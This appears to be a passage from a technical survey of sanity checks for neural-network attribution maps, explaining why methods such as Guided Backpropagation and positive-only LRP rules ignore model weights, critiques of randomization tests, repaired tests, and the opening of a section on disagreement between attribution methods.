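If two unrelated attribution maps both give black pixels a score of zero, the expected rank correlation between their absolute scores is 0.86 for an image that is half black and 0.98 for one that is 80% black, roughly the proportion in a picture of a handwritten digit. A researcher who compares absolute scores on digits would therefore find near-perfect agreement between two models that have nothing in common.

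Adebayo and colleagues checked the effect by multiplying a fixed input by pairs of random vectors. The input's structure dominated the products, especially when the input had many zeros. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect in a network trained on randomized data, where the gradient-times-input map of a handwritten 3 still looks like a 3.

Integrated Gradients has the same weakness. A linear model's gradient is $w$ everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, so its average is also $w$ and the scores are

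$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \, w_i$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires. They match the scores in the table when the baseline is black, but with a white baseline the white pixels would score 0. The pattern that remains after randomization therefore depends partly on the user's choice of baseline. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP approximate the same kind of product.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from the factor $x_i - x_i'$. They randomized an Inception network from the output layer downward and computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor. Without it, SSIM was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer onward. The rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized,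 much as the signed correlation did in 2018. The factor therefore explains a large part, but not all, of the visual resemblance.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. The drawback of dropping it permanently is that the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over this list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in this sum, and the list has no visible shape for the factor to preserve. After randomization, the median cosine similarity between the new maps and the originals was near zero, with or without the factor.

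Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps for text are more sensitive to the model's weights than maps for images. Their results support this less strongly than they seem to, because cosine similarity depends on signs, and the rank correlation for images was also near zero. The image maps looked stable only on SSIM, which the researchers did not use for text.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

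Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, yet its maps look even more like the photograph than those of methods that do. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by analysing a small network with random weights. The network slides $N$ filters over the image, passes their responses through ReLUs and combines the results into class scores.

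Take one patch $y$ of the image. Let $w_i$ be the weights of filter $i$, and let $V_i$ be the weight that its response at this patch has in the class score. The patch's contribution to the map is

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \, w_i \qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0) \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \, w_i$$

The bracket keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, all of which resemble it to some degree. They are otherwise random, so their differences cancel out when there are many of them. Their average is a positive multiple of $y$, so together the filters reproduce the patch.

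In the ordinary gradient, about half of the $V_i$ are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel and only noise remains. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative $V_i$ to zero, so the copies add up. Together, the patches approximately reproduce the original image. This happens for any class, because each class has its own random $V_i$ and about half of them are positive.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels. In their experiment, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat, while the gradient map was noise.

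A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise with either method. Each hidden unit takes in all 150,528 numbers of the photograph, while a convolutional filter takes in 147 at a time, so the average would have to include many more units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the photograph, a fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

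The same analysis covers DeconvNet, an older method that blocks negative signals on the way back but ignores whether the ReLU was active on the way forward. On the small network it gives noise because it also counts filters that don't respond to the patch. Adding max-pooling, which passes on only the largest response in each small window, made the cat visible. The largest response is usually positive, so the pooling layer does the selection that DeconvNet leaves out.

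The argument relies more on observation for trained networks, whose weights aren't random. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues found that the units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 had very similar distributions of weights. They infer that each unit sends back nearly the same picture, so the map barely depends on the chosen class.

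One experiment mixed trained and random layers in VGG-16. When the convolutional layers were trained, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomizing only a middle one brought back much of the background. With every layer random, the map showed the whole photograph in fine detail. The map therefore depends mostly on the weights in the layers furthest from the output.

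Two more tests confirmed that Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly depend on the class. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with gradient saliency than with either of these methods. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two stayed almost the same, so they would have shown a user the panda's outline as the explanation for "busby".

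In the 2018 randomization test, Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the test's code kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomized. The 2018 figures therefore overstate how stable these maps are. The bug does not explain the maps' insensitivity to the last layers, which Sixt and colleagues reproduced with their own code.

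### Why the class can drop out of relevance maps

Some versions of LRP share out relevance according to positive contributions only. This is the $z^+$ rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(x_i w_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i'} \max(x_{i'} w_{i'j}, 0)} \, R_j$$

Researchers arrived at this rule more than once. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop both use it, although the two methods have separate justifications.

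For each layer $i$, the fractions in this formula form a matrix $Z_i$ with no negative entries. The map for a class is $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$, where $v$ is a vector whose only non-zero entry is the one for that class. Each column of the product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$ is therefore the map for one class, up to a scaling factor. Sixt and colleagues showed that these columns become more and more alike as the number of layers grows.

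A network with two pixels, two classes and the same matrix at every layer makes this visible:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the left column be the map for "cat" and the right column the map for "dog". After one layer, the first pixel has 67% of the relevance in the cat map and 33% in the dog map. After three layers, it has 52% and 48%. The cosine similarity between the columns is 0.80 after one layer, 0.976 after two, and 0.997 after three.

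The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces mixtures of these columns with no negative weights, and such mixtures can't leave the cone. Sixt and colleagues proved that the cone narrows to a single direction if the sequence of matrices approaches a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The product then has rank one and can be written as $c\gamma^T$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of numbers. For any class $v$,

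$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v) \, c$$

Here $\gamma^T v$ is a single number, so the class can change only the strength or the sign of the map $c$. Rescaling the map for display removes any difference in strength. The final layer, which distinguishes cat from dog, then has no influence on which pixels the map highlights.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. The columns of $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ stay at right angles however many times the matrix is multiplied by itself, because it only rotates and stretches. But negative entries don't always prevent convergence. The general LRP rule multiplies positive contributions by $\alpha$ and subtracts negative ones multiplied by $\beta$. With the common setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the columns still converged in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, they converged less on VGG-16,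 but the maps were noisier.

Those experiments used 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, and also randomized the weights from the last layer downward. The affected methods' maps had an SSIM close to 1 in both tests. The other methods' maps scored between 0.4 and 0.8 in the class comparison.

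An experiment to locate the loss replaced the backward signal at one layer with two different lists of random numbers and measured how similar the two signals became closer to the input. For the affected methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, though convergence was weaker for the noisier LRP setting on VGG-16. Under the $z^+$ rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. In a simulation with layer sizes taken from VGG-16, multiplying seven non-negative matrices was enough to make the columns of their product identical to within rounding error.

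The affected methods were Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP with separate positive and negative contributions, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, which blocks all but the largest backward signals. The proof doesn't cover all of them. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with estimates of the signal each unit detects. It converged in the experiments, but they used only one set of these estimates. The proof doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet or RectGrad because their backward pass is no longer a plain product of matrices. They fail for the reason Nie and colleagues gave.

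DeepLIFT did not converge, and neither did the basic LRP rule, which on ReLU networks amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but it lets each affect the other at the next layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP don't have this problem because they either use the network's true gradient or don't use its internal layers.

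Convolution slows the convergence. A filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so columns that belong to distant parts of the image don't overlap, and they stay at right angles. The class can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but it can't change which details stand out within a region. This limits the popular remedy of using the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers and the $\alpha\beta$ rule for the convolutional ones. With this remedy, randomization did change the maps on VGG-16, but mostly by brightening or dimming regions. On ResNet-50 the maps still converged across the whole image, because its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells.

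*Playing the Network Backward* found further evidence that information about the model is lost before the backward pass reaches the pixels. It treats a backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between the paths of two networks. This distance separated trained networks from randomized ones even where their maps looked alike.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that convergence to rank one is only part of the explanation. They show that Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, the $z^+$ rule and Deep Taylor decomposition all drop terms that would pull the map away from the input. This extends Nie and colleagues' result from normally distributed weights to any random weights that favour no direction. On VGG-16, the maps reproduced the image about as well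 with weights drawn from a ring as with normally distributed weights, and much less well with uniformly distributed weights, as Zheng and colleagues had predicted.

Zheng and colleagues then deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. If the lower layers sent every signal back in the same direction, changes above them should not affect the maps. But the result weakens Sixt and colleagues' argument less than Zheng and colleagues suggest, because convolutional layers converge only region by region, and deleting weights can switch off whole regions. It does show that these maps are insensitive to randomizing the upper layers' weights, but not to every change in those layers.

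### Edges from an untrained filter

In a workshop paper that preceded their main study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, conjectured that a network's architecture largely determines the simple features in its lower layers, and that these features dominate the maps. Their main study worked this out for a network with one 3 by 3 filter $w$. The network applies the filter everywhere, passes the responses through ReLUs and adds them up:

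$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0, (w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl}$$

The image affects a pixel's score only by determining which of the nine ReLUs around that pixel are on. In a flat area they are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same score. At an edge, some may be on and others off, which gives a different score.

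A single row of pixels can show this. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and let the filter add a pixel to its left neighbour and subtract its right neighbour. The response is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ in the dark area and $5 + 5 - 5 = 5$ in the bright area. At the last dark pixel it is $1 + 1 - 5 = -3$, so the ReLU there is off and all the others are on. The gradients for the second to seventh pixels are 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1. They differ only around the edge, although the filter has learned nothing.

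The same filter would miss an edge from bright to dark, where all its responses stay positive. A network with many random filters would detect edges in more directions.

Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all behaved like edge detectors on the one-filter network. They tentatively suggested that the same principle might hold for stacked layers. Caution is warranted because this network gives every response a weight of +1 in the output, so no negative signals arise and the ordinary gradient is the same as Guided Backpropagation. With random positive and negative output weights, as in Nie and colleagues' network, the ordinary gradient becomes noise.

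### Which methods each mechanism affects

A method that multiplies by the input should look stable when maps are compared by absolute scores or SSIM, but not by signed scores. The effect should be strongest when many features are at their baseline. This matches the 2018 results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. SHAP should be affected too, because in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from its average. But positive and negative contributions can cancel within one of KernelSHAP's patches, as they do within a word. This may be why KernelSHAP's rank correlation in the 2026 test was lower than Integrated Gradients'.

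Dropping negative signals should cause a more serious failure: even signed scores should stay the same, and maps for different classes should look alike. Guided Backpropagation's nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are consistent with this. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The failure should be worst when only the top layers are randomized and lessen as randomization reaches the bottom. On the pneumothorax X-rays, Guided Backpropagation passed only once every layer was randomized. The failure should also disappear on networks without ReLUs, as it did on EfficientDet-D0.

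The effect of convolution should appear in any method that uses gradients, but only weakly in deep networks, where the signs of the signals vary. Gradient saliency's rank correlation of 0.01 on a randomized VGG-16 suggests that the effect can be negligible in such networks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* attributes some of the remaining similarity to the test itself. It argues that low-noise maps should stay partly alike because the test changes certain statistics of the network's activations only mildly.

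## Objections to the randomization tests and the repaired versions

A method can fail a randomization test without being insensitive to the model if the test itself causes part of the similarity between the maps from before and after randomization. Critics have attributed this similarity to the use of absolute scores, images that contain only one object, and network features that remain after randomization. They have also found that a method can pass too easily, because a noisy map changes completely after almost any change to the weights.

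### Signed and absolute scores

The workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues first reported their findings compared absolute scores only. Two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients soon objected. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, repeated the test for their own method on 50 MNIST digits, with a black baseline, and calculated the rank correlation in three ways:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation with the original map as layers become random |
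|---|---|
| Absolute, all pixels | stays close to 1 |
| Absolute, only pixels that are not black | drops to about 0.4 and stays there |
| Signed, all pixels | drops to 0 |

The first result arises because black pixels score 0 for any network. The second falls only to 0.4 because each score is still multiplied by the pixel's brightness. Sundararajan and Taly confirmed this by multiplying digits by random numbers and comparing the products. The products had an average correlation of 0.424, so the trained and randomized networks agreed about as much as two lists of random numbers would after both were multiplied by the same digit.

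So when a method multiplies by the input, its correlation can be well above 0 even without any agreement. This alone may explain Integrated Gradients' correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 in the 2026 test on photographs.

Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the heat maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. For the trained network, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign. After randomization, the areas of each sign broke up into disconnected pieces, and parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative. The sum of the scores also shrank towards 0 as more layers became random, but this wasn't visible in the heat maps because each one was rescaled to the full range of colours, which made the weak maps look as strong as the original.

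In their main study, Adebayo and colleagues accepted the point about signed correlations but replied that people still see the bird in the map. On the ImageNet maps, SSIM and the HOG correlation also reflected this resemblance, even without absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues also argued that a property such as the sum of the scores doesn't affect how people perceive a heat map.

Sundararajan and Taly concede much of this. They write that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the pictures, and that their note does not show that attribution methods are trustworthy. Both sides agree that Integrated Gradients scores depend on the weights and that a heat map of absolute values can hide this, which is a good reason to keep the signs when using the method.

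### The choice of task

An MNIST picture contains only one digit on an empty background, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may too. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single centred object.

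They describe the test as a causal graph with four variables: the task, the image, the model (trained or random) and the map. Arrows run from the model and the image to the map, because both affect it. Arrows also run from the task to the model, which learned that task, and from the task to the image, which comes from that task's data. This connects the model to the map by a second route, which runs back from the model to the task and then through the image. Such a route through a common cause can distort an estimate of the model's effect on the map, which is called confounding. The standard remedy is to measure the effect separately for each task and then average:

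$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big] \, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network, and the last factor is the probability that image $x$ belongs to task $t$. The 2018 test is the special case where all tasks are natural ones, such as naming the digit.

The problem is that the result may not generalize across tasks, since a method's maps may stay the same on one task and change on another. "Confounding" is not quite the right word for this, because Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks on the same image, which already blocks the second route.

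Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where they knew which part of the image a correct map should highlight. In the simplest task, they erased half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. They then computed Guided Backpropagation maps for intact digits. The trained network's maps clearly differed from those of a network with random weights, although the two look alike when the network is trained to classify digits instead.

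In a second set of tasks, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network learned to identify which shape was added, if any, and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Given the same image, Guided Backpropagation and gradient saliency both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

In the third experiment, Yona and Greenfeld took small ImageNet pictures from ten classes and split the classes into two groups of five. They made each new image by placing a picture from the first group, such as an espresso, beside one from the second, such as a baboon, in random order. The label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. With either method, the maps for this network highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random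 network and for the network before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

These results are good evidence that Guided Backpropagation does not completely ignore the trained weights, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. But the two-object tasks are easy to pass, because a map only has to brighten the correct region. Modified backpropagation methods can often do this on convolutional networks, where the class information they lose is mainly in the details within a region. Training on a new task can also change the early layers, which affect a Guided Backpropagation map the most. When the predicted class changed but the weights did not, in Nie and colleagues' panda experiment, the map stayed almost the same.

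Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map used for debugging must depend on the model. They object that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between the methods once the test covers more tasks, because gradient saliency and Guided Backpropagation then both meet it.

The effect of randomization also depends on the type of network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared an image classifier with the language model BERT. They also measured infidelity, which for Integrated Gradients shows how far the scores are from satisfying completeness. During randomization, the average infidelity over ten images rose from 2.8 to about 12.7 million on the image classifier but stayed below $10^{-16}$ on BERT.

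Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that random weights made the image classifier's output less smooth, so the usual number of points no longer approximated the integral well. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth alternative reduced infidelity considerably. Larger outputs also raise infidelity, so the figure overstates the problem. But if their explanation is right, some of the change between the two image maps is numerical error, which would make Integrated Gradients look more sensitive to the weights than it is.

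### A conflict with occlusion tests

Occlusion tests change the image instead of the model: they cover the parts with the highest scores and record how far the output falls. In 2022, Binder, Weber and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Their occlusion test had four steps:

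1. Compute the map and find the small square region with the highest average score.
2. Replace this region with the same region from a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Record the probability that the network gives to the class.
4. Repeat with the next-highest region until 30 regions are blurred.

Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradient saliency, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the randomization test, but substantially better than all three on the occlusion test. Several versions of LRP also beat these three on occlusion.

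Occlusion tests also have weaknesses, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A partly blurred photograph is unlike the training data, and covering the regions differently could give a different result. Blurring also removes a region's texture but keeps its colours, so it does the most damage where there are many edges. Guided Backpropagation highlights edges for almost any class, so it may highlight the regions most damaged by blurring without reflecting what the network relies on. Running the test on the output of an edge detector would show how much this matters, but the comparison included only attribution methods.

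The conflict between the two rankings therefore doesn't show which one is wrong. Binder and colleagues argue that the flaw is in the randomization test, both in how it compares maps and in how it alters the network.

### Why noisy maps score well

For two windows $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, SSIM is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{c_2 + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

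where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average scores in the two windows, var is the variance within a window, cov the covariance between the windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. For scores between 0 and 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0009.

Suppose both windows have a variance of 0.04. If their scores are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the second fraction is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. The first fraction is at most 1, so SSIM is at most about 0.01. Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated scores give the lowest possible SSIM unless the covariance is negative. A program that returned random numbers without using the network would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

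Adding noise to a map has a similar effect. A method that ignores the weights produces the same map before and after randomization, so SSIM is 1. If each copy then gets separate noise with three times the map's variance, the copies share only a quarter of their variance. SSIM drops to about 0.26, although the method still ignores the weights.

Other measures have the same weakness. The rank correlation between unrelated maps is 0, which also counts as a perfect result. Binder and colleagues also scaled each map so that its average squared score was 1, then computed the mean squared difference between maps. With this scaling, the mean squared difference between unrelated maps whose scores average zero is 2, and the results for gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients were close to 2.

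The gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise. Gradient times input has the same problem, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have it to a lesser degree. A low similarity between attributions before and after randomization may therefore be due to the changed weights, the noise or both. The version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* published in 2023 adds that tuning a method's settings on this test may make the method noisier.

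SSIM can also be misleadingly high. Where both maps are nearly blank, every average and variance is close to 0, so both fractions are close to 1. Two maps with the same blank background will then have a high SSIM even if the signs elsewhere are unrelated. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar by SSIM in 2018 even though their signed rank correlation had vanished.

Noise can explain why gradient saliency passes the randomization tests, but not why Guided Backpropagation fails them. To explain that failure, Binder and colleagues examined how randomization changes the network.

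### What randomization leaves in place

Top-down randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. The output is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained part and $g$ is the randomized part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map must give the pixel a score of 0 both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike.

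Binder and colleagues illustrated this with LRP maps for VGG-16. They left the network unchanged up to layer 12 and randomized the layers above it five times. For a photograph of a man holding a fish, the maps highlighted the outlines of the fish and the fingers every time and marked the surface of the lake behind them as unimportant. A map computed for layer 12 without the layers above it had much of the same pattern.

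Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the layer's output. Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34 and compared the network's scores for all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the part that came through the random weights was very different. Since the network's output had changed little, a faithful map should not have changed much.

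Their most general argument concerns large activations. A unit just above the trained layers adds up the activations below it, each multiplied by a random weight. Take two sets of these activations, $L$ and $S$, where every activation in $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in $S$. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, each set's total is also normally distributed around zero. The ratio of the two totals then follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak and very heavy tails. Given that the total of $L$ is positive, the probability that the total of $S$ is at least as large is no more than

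$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(K \sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

where $|L|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of activations in the sets. For sets of equal size and $K = 2$, this is about 0.15. For $K = 10$ it is about 0.03. Large activations will therefore tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. Methods such as gradient times input, SHAP and some versions of LRP give higher scores to inputs that contribute more to a unit, so the same regions of the map will tend to stay bright.

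The figure of 0.15 is less striking when compared with the 0.25 that the formula gives for two equal sets of identical activations ($K = 1$). It gives 0.25 because the total of $S$ is negative half the time and smaller than that of $L$ in half of the remaining cases. Making one set twice as large therefore lowers the probability only from 0.25 to 0.15. If only the size of the contribution counts, as in a map of absolute scores, the weaker set still contributes more about 30% of the time.

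The gaps between large and small activations in real networks are often wider than a factor of two. Binder and colleagues compared the largest 5 to 15% of activations in each layer with the smallest 10 to 50%, and the resulting probabilities were low on all three networks. Many of the smaller activations were close to zero. However, the theorem covers only one unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples for whole networks.

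These are good reasons to expect some similarity after top-down randomization, but they don't explain a similarity close to 1. For modified backpropagation methods, Sixt and colleagues found values that high even between the maps for two different classes. Both maps in that comparison come from the same weights, so what survives randomization can't explain their similarity.

### Two repaired tests

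In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the test for noise and for the order of randomization. They had presented an earlier version of both corrections at a 2023 workshop, in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Two of them had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

Their smooth test averages out the noise before it compares the maps:

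1. Make 50 copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Randomize the network from the lowest layer upward.
4. At each stage, compute and average the maps for the same 50 copies, and measure the SSIM between this average and the original one.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made gradient saliency and SmoothGrad do much worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, but barely changed the results for Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging 50 copies removes most of the noise, then noise accounts for only about a tenth of that gap.

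Hedström and colleagues found little change in the results beyond 50 copies, but even 50 require a lot of computation. The averaging also makes gradient saliency harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which is itself an average over noisy copies. A user who will look at a noisy map may not want a test that removes the noise first.

Reversing the order of randomization made more of a difference. Randomizing a single layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomization began at the bottom. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, now changed clearly. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation maps depend mostly on the early layers. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

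The efficient test does without a similarity measure. It needs only two maps per image:

1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Sort its scores into 100 bins and calculate the entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly.
3. Randomize all the weights, compute a new map and calculate its entropy.
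4. Divide the increase in entropy by the original entropy.

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. Hedström and colleagues count a high score as good because a random network's output contains less information, so its map should look more disordered. A map that was already noisy can't become much noisier, so noise no longer gives the advantage it gave in the original test.

The efficient test relies on entropy, which ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, the result would be 0 even though the map would be completely different. A method could also get a high value if its scores became more evenly spread but the order of the pixels stayed the same. The efficient test therefore measures something other than what the original test was meant to measure, and the two can disagree for that reason alone.

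Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation ranked above gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 result. This fits Nie and colleagues' analysis, in which Guided Backpropagation recovers the whole photograph in fine detail when the network is fully random, so a map that was mostly blank becomes more complex. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included random numbers generated without using the network. These ranked lower than on the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still beat ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin.

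To compare the tests themselves, they checked whether each test's results stayed the same after small changes to the inputs or weights and changed after large ones. They combined the outcomes into a reliability score from 0 to 1 for four groups of methods on each of the four combinations. The efficient test had the highest score in nine of the 16 cases and the smooth test in the other seven, but the average scores were close, at 0.65 for the efficient test, 0.62 for the smooth test and 0.61 for the original. In many cases the difference is smaller than the reported spread, so the repairs are at best a modest improvement.

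Researchers have since used both the old and new tests. *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates how uncertain attribution scores are, uses the efficient test because the original takes too much computation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to classifiers of satellite and aerial images, alongside a test that measures the SSIM between the maps for two classes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the original test as a measure of fidelity and cites both Binder and Hedström.

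*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) still runs the original test, but randomizes the layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. Its method explains why a network places two images, such as a bee and a fly, close together or far apart. Randomizing any one of three layers reduced the rank correlation to about 0.1, but randomizing a fourth left it at 0.92. Testing only that fourth layer would have made the method look insensitive to the model.

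### A check for passing or failing

Binder and colleagues accept that a change to the model should change the map. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, not to rank methods that pass the test. They also suggest ways to make the score fairer, such as ignoring pixels that the trained layers don't respond to, or leaving out the part of a map that comes through skip connections. These corrections are hard to define in general and may have to differ between architectures, whereas the original test works on any network.

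If any change in the map counts as a pass, every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including Guided Backpropagation, so the check doesn't help users choose between them. It is more useful when the user changes the part of the model that matters for their question. Someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another can randomize the last layers, or request the map for a different class, and reject the method if the map stays the same. Guided Backpropagation fails this check on ordinary photographs, and LeGrad failed it on photographs of cattle. Someone who only wants to know whether training affected the map can randomize the early layers instead, and Guided Backpropagation passes that check.

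## How often attribution methods disagree

The choice of attribution method matters mainly when methods give different maps for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists how often the maps conflict, then measured how much six methods agreed.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance for half an hour each. All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so the 84% may not hold for data scientists in general.

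The interviewees typically look at the five to ten features with the largest scores. Most consider two maps to disagree if the maps have different top features (84% of interviewees), give these features different signs (76%) or rank them in a different order (72%). Many (64%) also check which of two particular features ranks higher, such as salary or credit score in a loan decision.

One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one map and against it in another. The model looked sensible in the first map and broken in the second, so the interviewee's trust in it depended on which method they ran.

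Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that scores can't be compared across methods. For example, LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features. Krishna and colleagues therefore measure agreement only by which features rank highest, their order and their signs.

### Six measures of agreement

Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in maps $a$ and $b$, and let $r_a(s)$ be the position of feature $s$ in map $a$. The first two measures are

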